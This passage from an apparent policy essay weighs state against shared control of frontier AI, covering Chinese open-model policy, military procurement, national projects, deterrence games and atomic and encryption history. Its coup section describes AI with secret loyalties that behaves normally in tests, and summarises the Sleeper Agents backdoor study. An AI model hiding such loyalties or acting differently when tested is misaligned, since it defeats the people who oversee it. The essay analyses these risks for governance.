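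The policy also suits the government because cheap models that anyone can download make other countries less dependent on American suppliers. President Xi Jinping again promoted open source at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Chinese developers also cite security, arguing that defenders can inspect an open model and adapt it to their own systems. The risk has probably seemed tolerable so far, partly because the best Chinese models have trailed the American ones.

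Leaders of Chinese labs said at the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) that they felt no government pressure to stop releasing open models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suggests that this consensus may be less durable than they believe. It would be hardest to maintain if a Chinese model became as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, because Beijing could not keep published weights away from foreign spies or criminals at home. In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed three tiers of regulation for open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Basic tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. The most sensitive models would be barred from public release or restricted to use within China.

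Financial pressure could also change the policy. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, links the weak profits of China's AI industry to its habit of publishing models now and hoping for revenue later. A lab under pressure from investors might stop publishing its best model even without a government order.

For now, the October draft promises automatic licences for open-source releases and exempts technology that is already public. But exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Registration partly closes the gap in the filing system, because officials can learn about a release before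 the weights are public, while they can still prevent it.

### Do the armed forces use commercial models?

The Cairo Review is partly right that there is no evidence Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, but the claim is too broad.

The best public evidence that parts of the Chinese military want DeepSeek's and Alibaba's AI models comes from procurement records. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen about a dozen tenders from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) referred to DeepSeek's models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek.

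However, a tender is only a buyer's request, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek sold anything. DeepSeek's weights are public, so a defence contractor can build on them without telling the company. Researchers linked to the PLA have already adapted Meta's Llama.

An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records. Reuters could not verify this, and the number of mentions cannot show whether DeepSeek helped willingly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis, and the department did not publish its evidence.

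Contract awards are better evidence than tenders or accusations because they name the supplier. A 2025 CSET study of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024 found many private firms among the winners, including an affiliate of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that also develops large language models. This seems to conflict with the claim that Chinese AI companies have kept out of defence work. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the public record shows military interest in their models but no working relationship as close as the one between Anthropic and the NSA, where Anthropic has reportedly placed engineers. Secret contracts would not appear in these records, so the actual relationships could be closer.

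### Are the labs already nationalized?

Many American analysts think so, according to The Cairo Review, and they have a reasonable case. A government that can block a chatbot, choose a lab's chips, hold its engineers' passports and cancel its sale to a foreign buyer has most of the powers an owner would want. A Chinese lab is also much less likely than Anthropic to sue its government and win.

The Cairo Review prefers the other reading, that Beijing steers AI labs rather than seizing them because a seizure could slow their work and drive away their best researchers, as it could in the United States. Official documents strongly emphasize pay, compute and support for private firms, which suggests that leaders understand this risk. The travel limits suggest otherwise, since a talented student in California may hesitate to join a lab that will keep her passport.

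The two readings partly describe different powers. Chinese companies usually own their models, keep the weights and decide what to build. The state can block public releases at home and is developing the power to block transfers abroad. It sets firm limits on content but does not usually choose a model's individual customers. This is more state control than American labs face, but it is still some way short of running the companies.

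Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes light regulation until 2020, then a crackdown on technology companies, then looser regulation from 2022 as the government tried to revive growth. Confidence in Chinese technology and the strength of the economy used to rise and fall together. They have moved in opposite directions since DeepSeek's breakthrough, so leaders have reasons both to tighten control and to relax it.

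The Cairo Review expects formal nationalization only in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, a disastrous cyberattack or an indispensable lab's refusal to cooperate. Even then, Beijing would probably start by forcing companies to grant access and giving them direct instructions.

### How Chinese analysts read Washington

An essay in The Cairo Review says Chinese analysts see a similar merger of state and company in the United States. They take the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic and the engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once its AI becomes strategically important. The essay does not name these analysts, so it is hard to tell how common this view is, but other reporting fits it. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the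 cybersecurity company 360, has said that China needs to develop its own version.

This reading leaves out a lot. Anthropic sued the US government, which an arm of the state would not normally do, and won one of its two cases. But a Chinese security official has to plan for what the NSA can do with the model, and Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance cover only Americans.

Chinese commentators also use American policy to justify China's. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan and others all control technology exports, and that China's catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" its most advanced work. The American order against Anthropic's models may have made this argument more persuasive. The order also gave foreign companies a reason to download Chinese models, and Beijing must decide how capable a model to let them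 keep.

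## Is state control safer than shared control?

State control would probably make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. But it would also make it easier for a president or a few officials to misuse one, and it could push rival states into a faster race. Shared control spreads power among several parties, but they may disagree or act too slowly. Which is safer depends partly on which of these dangers is worst.

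In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four possible futures against four dangers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. One of the four dangers is "harmful lock-in", in which bad conditions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship.

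| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and MIRI favours the option that scores best. But MIRI rates a national project better than lightly regulated companies only on misuse. It rates the project no better on loss of control, and worse on war and lock-in. The table also has no row for cooperative deployment, which would keep frontier models in use on agreed terms, whereas a halt would stop frontier development and deployment.

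### The arguments for state control

Democracies do not normally let private citizens own the most destructive weapons. If a frontier model can shut down a power grid, its developer has something close to a weapon, and voters did not choose the people who run these companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Segal warns that a lab with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or develop exotic weapons to seize power.

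But state control usually means control by the executive branch, often in secret. Democratic authority also depends on Congress, the courts and a public that can find out what officials did. The White House kept its 2026 review framework secret, so voters could hardly judge how well it worked. Congress could ban a dangerous use of AI by both companies and the armed forces, without letting officials choose each customer. The democratic argument therefore supports laws on AI more clearly than it supports executive control.

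A supporter of state control could reply that five governments can't spend a week negotiating while attackers use a model to disable hospitals. A shared arrangement could deal with such emergencies by letting any member suspend access immediately but requiring every member's consent to expand it. However, a member could also use this power to suspend a model to help its own companies.

Governments may also be better at protecting model weights. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if a single project replaced the competing Western developers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large one would have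 more staff and buildings for spies to exploit.

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, whose spies are among the most capable and would have a stronger motive to steal from a centralised project. Governments lose secrets too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the NSA had failed to protect, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of them to lock computers in British hospitals. The government could also require private labs to meet strict security standards, or help pay for the security, without deciding who uses the labs' models.

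A third argument is that state control could end the race between companies, which antitrust law makes it hard for them to end by agreement. A single project would remove the commercial pressure to launch early, though teams inside it might still compete. But it would also remove some useful competition, because rival companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research partly to look more responsible. Regulation that applied to every lab could reduce the pressure to cut corners while keeping these benefits.

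Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for public ownership in an essay on Schneier on Security. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, they want the government to turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities. Congress would oversee the research, and the public would get models without advertising or pressure to maximise profits. The labs could also stop duplicating each other's large training runs.

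Investors have not abandoned Anthropic so far, but if they did, the public would take on the company's costs as well as its gains. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research portfolio at $200 billion, less than a quarter of Anthropic's future spending commitments. A public agency could cancel some of those commitments and would still have paying customers, but it would add a very large amount to the budget. The government could also tax the companies' profits without owning or running the companies.

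Several readers of the essay had a more basic objection, and one argued that the current administration would use the labs for authoritarian control rather than the public good. Schneier and Sanders' plan partly guards against this because local or regional bodies could own the data centres, so a president would need the cooperation of many operators. That makes their version of public ownership closer to shared control than a single national project would be.

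### How a few people could use AI to seize power

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse.

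One risk of state control is that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. A defence ministry might automate its drones, then its logistics, then much of its planning, each time for good military reasons. If all these systems followed the president's orders even when they were illegal, the president could use them against parliament without needing any officers to cooperate.

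AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A few engineers might train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person. If that model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Current methods might not detect it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, although the researchers had planted a simple instruction and knew what to look for.

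The remaining route is exclusive access. A small group might have models far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anything its opponents can use. Even a lead of a few months could matter if those models were also speeding up AI research.

State control could make each of these easier. A government already has an army to automate, can classify a model's training records, and can legally keep the best systems for itself. A national project would also remove many outside checks. Amazon's researchers could report a flaw in Fable 5 because they worked for another company, and Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it was a separate organization. Forethought points out that a single project would leave fewer people with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing.

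The chief executive of an AI company could do all of this too, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about company heads as well as heads of state. An unsupervised private lab could be more dangerous than a public project with independent auditors. The three researchers recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and that several institutions get access to powerful capabilities. A national project could adopt all three measures. For example, Congress might have its own technical staff test the military's models, and courts might use comparable AI systems to examine evidence.

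It is hard to make such rules last. Unlike a company that sells a bad product, a national project can't lose customers to a rival, and the officials who wrote its safeguards can usually rewrite them. Forethought has not seen a plan for checks and balances that looks strong enough to restrain a project once it has enormous power.

The Pentagon's demand for models without usage limits raises a related problem. Armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, but a model that replaced a soldier and obeyed every instruction would carry them out.

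No one has yet used AI to carry out a coup, and current models make too many mistakes to replace an army. The argument is about what becomes possible as models improve. It deserves weight now mainly because a government would find it hard to give up exclusive control once that control had become valuable.

### One national project or several companies?

A government could control several private labs without merging them, so state control does not require a single project. A merger would still be tempting, since it would pool the labs' chips and staff.

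Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It stresses that the answer is very uncertain. The effect on racing with China is especially hard to predict. Pooling chips could speed up early progress and give the United States a larger lead, which it could then use to slow down and test its models properly.

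That plan could go wrong in several ways. China might merge its own labs in response, which would leave the lead unchanged, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The American project might become bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to explain why it should pause just as it was winning.

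Pooling would also leave the public with less access to AI. Companies that compete for customers have a strong reason to sell their best models widely and cheaply, while a single project could keep its best model to itself. It could license other companies to adapt and sell the model, but it could also cancel those licences.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores having several governments build AGI together. This would stop any one government from setting the terms, provided the voting rules gave the smaller members real power. It would not restore competition between developers, and if China stayed outside the project, China might see little difference between it and an American one.

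An American national project could start the race that its supporters say they need to win, because China may not be racing yet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. In 2024, by contrast, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The best answer from supporters of a national project is that China could change course quickly, and that the United States would regret having waited.

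### Would rival states sabotage a national project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will attack any project that seems close to giving one state dominance. It calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres and their energy supply (Delaney, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*). Because each state expects this response, none rushes to build superintelligence. To keep the stand-off stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres away from cities, letting rivals see more of what happens inside them, and making clear in advance how a conflict would escalate.

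Critics doubt that the threat would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a government knows when a nuclear attack has happened. AI has no obvious equivalent. A training run that produces a slightly better coding assistant may look much like one that leads to superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says the threat can prevent something only if rivals are able to spot a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time.

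Barnett and Scher explain that MAIM also requires a project to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. A national project would presumably try to keep out everyone. If it succeeded, rivals could no longer sabotage it covertly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that deterrence would then rest on threats to fire missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. So better protection for the weights, one of the main attractions of state control, could increase the risk of war.

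Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would passively let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage even without a theory of it, so it is better to make the threats as stable as possible. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage but not to rely on it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might provoke a similar crisis.

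*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the same fear but concludes that the United States should not race. People who want it to race usually assume that the first superintelligence would overpower every other country's armed forces. If so, China and Russia would have strong reason to stop the American project by force. The United States could avoid this danger in only three cases. Its rivals might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have no reason to race. It might hide the project, but a project that large is hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but a race that close would leave no time for safety work.

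The American lead disappears if China can steal the model weights, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack. A system that could defeat foreign armies could also overpower its own country's institutions, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it wins the AI race.

Most of this depends on superintelligence arriving suddenly. Mazarr expects it to develop through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, but a country would also gain less from a national project. Supporters of such a project cannot easily claim the benefits of a sudden, decisive victory while assuming progress gradual enough to reduce the risk of war.

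Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while improving their intelligence gathering and keeping up in AI development. Above all, he wants them to become more resilient by protecting data centres, power grids and hospitals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience depends on ordinary institutions being able to protect themselves, and a hospital can't fix its software flaws with a model that only the NSA may use. This is a reason to share defensive models with vetted users, including users in allied countries.

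### A simple game between two states

A simple game theory model can show how much trust two states need before restraint makes sense. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to race for superintelligence or restrain themselves. The first number in each box is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
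| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does best when both hold back. Restraining alone is the worst outcome, so neither wants to restrain if it expects the other to race. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain. Then A expects:

- from restraint, 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- from racing, 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is at least as good as racing for A when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p ≥ 1/2. A doesn't have to be certain that B will show restraint, but it must think B is at least as likely to do so as to race.

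Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their own example, mutual restraint is worth 10 and the other payoffs are the same as above, so A needs only p ≥ 1/9, or about 11%. Two governments need less trust in each other when they fear a race more.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4 and mutual restraint stays at 3, racing gives A 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is always one more than the 3p it gets from restraint. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone cannot solve it.

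Inspections might make mutual restraint hold. Suppose both states have agreed to restrain themselves, and B would catch A's cheating in time with probability d. If B catches it, B races too and each state gets 1; otherwise, A gets 4. Cheating therefore gives A an average payoff of d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − 3d. Mutual restraint gives A 3, so it holds when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, or d ≥ 1/3.

A one-in-three chance of catching cheating is a modest requirement, but the required chance rises with the value of winning. If winning alone is worth V, and V is at least 3, the required probability is (V − 3)/(V − 1). For V = 100, inspectors would have to catch 98% of cheating. Anyone who thinks the winner of the race will rule the world should therefore demand almost perfect inspections. Inspectors would also have to discover a secret project before it won, which makes the requirement harder to meet.

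A frightened government might race even if it took the dangers seriously. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then race. If an agreement cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would do better to hold back.

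The simple game assumes that the two states are equally advanced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model in which one state can be ahead, the value of winning can vary, nobody knows for certain whether superintelligence is possible, and racing brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both sides. If that catastrophe seems bad enough, each state holds back whatever the other does. If it seems less bad, both may race, especially when they are almost level. Sometimes the leader pauses for safety while the state behind it races to catch up, which can't happen in the simple game because its players are identical.

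In the richer model, sharing AI could have opposite effects on the incentive to race. If the loser still gets much of the benefit, winning matters less, which makes restraint easier. But sharing can also help the weaker state catch up, and states are most tempted to race when they are nearly equal. Giving remote access for medical or defensive uses would probably be safer in this respect than sharing weights or training methods.

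Both models leave out companies, allies and terrorists as players. They also leave out that real states make many decisions over several years, can slow down without stopping, and may misread each other's intentions. Neither model accounts for the fact that inspections can expose military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

The models also treat each state as a single player, although its leaders and citizens may want different things. A president who expected to control the winning system personally might value racing alone at 10 instead of 4. Inspectors would then have to catch cheating 78% of the time instead of 33%.

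## What do atomic energy and encryption show about state control?

The US government has tried to control two earlier technologies that had both military and civilian uses. It kept atomic energy under tight control at home and later helped set up an international inspection system, although its monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years. It also restricted encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, but gave up most of those restrictions in 2000. Encryption was harder to control in large part because a program can fit on a few printed pages, whereas a bomb needs uranium and enormous plants.

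### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The army ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, and in October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy in peacetime. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against the bill, partly because they thought military secrecy would stifle research. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge, and President Truman signed a version of it on 1 August 1946.

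The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and nearly all the plants that made it. Companies could run the plants as contractors but not own them. The government therefore had every power that AI developers now start with, from ownership to deciding how the technology was used.

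Civilian control of the weapons did not last. The commission at first kept the finished bombs, but the armed forces held most of them by the end of the 1950s.

The Act also made most information about atomic weapons, fissile material and atomic power secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it. A physicist with no government funding could in theory break the law by publishing her own calculations. Higher courts have never decided whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after another article on the subject appeared. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, think the government dropped the case because it was almost certain to lose.

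The secrecy rules cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1944 to keep collaborating after the war, but most members of Congress did not know this when they passed the Act. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

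Americans had some reason to fear leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, though he did so in 1945, before the Act existed. Britain might have wanted its own bomb anyway, but the American rules left it little choice.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

While Congress was debating control at home, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how the world could control the bomb. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejected a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors. If every country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to track each kilogram of uranium and guess how its owners intended to use it.

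The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still get licences from it for safer work, such as making isotopes for hospitals. An inspector who found a secret national enrichment plant would not have to prove what it was for, because the plant itself would break the rules. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own.

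This would have meant giving up the United States' lead. In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants admit that any such plan would end the American monopoly sooner, though they thought the monopoly would disappear anyway.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch had a point, since a rule without penalties is weak, but punishing a great power could mean war even if no country could veto the punishment.

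The Soviet Union answered five days later with a plan to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and work out inspection afterwards. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto in a UN where the Americans could usually count on a majority.

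Writers still disagree about how fair the American offer was. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the American pledge to disarm later a "pinky promise". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the 1970s, describes the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Stalin would probably have refused the original version too, because he was unlikely to let inspectors roam the country and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

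In 1946 each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The simple game between two states leaves out this problem because both players move at once.

### Reactors in return for inspection

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller bargain, in which an international agency would share atomic technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb by then, so the United States had less to protect, and American companies wanted to sell reactors. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence and let the government share civilian technology with friendly countries.

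The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It helped countries get reactors, fuel and training. In return, they promised not to use this help for weapons and let inspectors check. These checks, called safeguards, work like an audit. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material there, take samples, and use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved anything between visits. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what the agency assumes a country would need for a first bomb.

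At first, a country could accept inspectors at one reactor and run another without them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but did not require this of the five nuclear powers it recognised.

The bargain also helped some countries move towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors during the 1980s while they checked the material it had declared. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. American promises to defend allies are part of the reason the number is so low.

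Countries accepted nuclear inspection largely because suppliers could offer them something they wanted and could not easily make. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would need to include a similar inducement.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments and armies were nearly the only users of serious encryption. Academics then published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA, which intercepts foreign governments' messages, worried that those governments would adopt codes it could not break.

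*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two clumsy attempts to restrict cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the organisers of an engineering symposium that its cryptography papers might break arms export law. The organisers held the symposium anyway, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own. The patent office then ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

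According to Diffie and Landau, the government wanted the same "born classified" power over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) also considered the two subjects together, in neighbouring chapters of a report on secrecy.

The government did not get this power. A nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, considered compulsory review of cryptography papers and rejected it. Instead, researchers could choose to send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The NSA would explain any objections as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member committee, three of whose members were chosen by the president's science adviser, and could ignore its conclusion.

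By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and the parties settled both cases amicably. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, partly because he thought a voluntary system could be a step towards a compulsory one. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The scheme was manageable because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year.

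### Encryption as a munition

The government could not control encryption research, so it concentrated on sales. It had classed encryption as a munition since the early Cold War, which meant a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. The State Department issued these licences on the NSA's advice, and approval could take months. A software company that sold through shops often did not know who its customers were.

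In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key, the American government standard, had 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years. Officials could therefore approve encryption that would stop a casual eavesdropper but that the NSA could still break.

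The rule also weakened security inside the United States. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and selling two versions was expensive. As a result, many Americans got the weak version. Something similar happened in June 2026, when a rule about foreigners cut off all of Anthropic's customers.

Strong encryption spread anyway. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies were soon on the internet. A grand jury investigated him but brought no charges. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. In 1993 the government offered companies a stronger standard, known as Clipper, with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but few companies bought it.

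### What ended the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in February 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a munitions licence to publish an encryption program. The program, Snuffle, filled fewer than four printed pages. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. The appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999. In her opinion (Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*), Judge Betty Fletcher objected that officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason or delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and that no court could review a refusal.

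The government won a rehearing, which voided this ruling, and loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. In 2003 a judge dismissed the rest of the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A blog post from the time, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed (2003)*, accused the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

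The dates partly support this. President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department on 15 November 1996, less than a month before a ruling against the munitions rules. New rules came in January 2000, while the rehearing was pending. They let companies sell ordinary products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

But the litigation probably affected the timing of the change more than its direction. When Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department, the White House (1996) cited its growing civilian use and the value of the market to the American economy. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were willing to supply it. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, cited studies that had found hundreds of encryption products made outside the United States. Clipper failed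 because customers did not want it, not because a court blocked it. The looser rules also survived the attacks of 2001, as Diffie and Landau argue in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, even though no binding court ruling protected them.

### The request of late 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing this kind of work. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview, none of which affected systems in use. But the company was also talking privately with the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google) told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly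 could with enough compute.

The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, traces this to a New York Times story based on unnamed sources. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. OpenAI had already told its researchers in mid-November to stop using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

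Three days earlier, the two companies had responded jointly without mentioning a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. But they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

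Outsiders cannot judge how serious the encryption weaknesses are. On 2 December an NSA notice called them "a significant threat", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The request resembles the voluntary review scheme of the early 1980s in some ways, since the NSA was again asking private researchers for restraint without clear legal authority to require it. But the earlier scheme concerned publication and had published rules and a right of appeal, whereas the reported request was secret and concerned the research itself. One reason for the secrecy was that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA also appears to have been more protective of the public this time. It urged everyone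 to move quickly to stronger encryption, which will presumably make some of its own eavesdropping harder.

VandeHei goes further, claiming that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the "voluntary" review of new models is much closer to licensing than officials admit. But the article names none of these models and does not explain what legal power the administration used.

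### How closely AI resembles either case

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Uranium, reactors and enrichment plants | None beyond an ordinary computer | Advanced chips, data centres and electricity |
| Ease of copying | Designs easy to copy, fissile material impossible | Almost free | Weights easy to copy once someone has access |
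| Ownership | Government | Companies, universities and hobbyists | Mostly companies |
| Civilian value | Large, but mostly still to come | Large and growing quickly | Large and already part of daily work |
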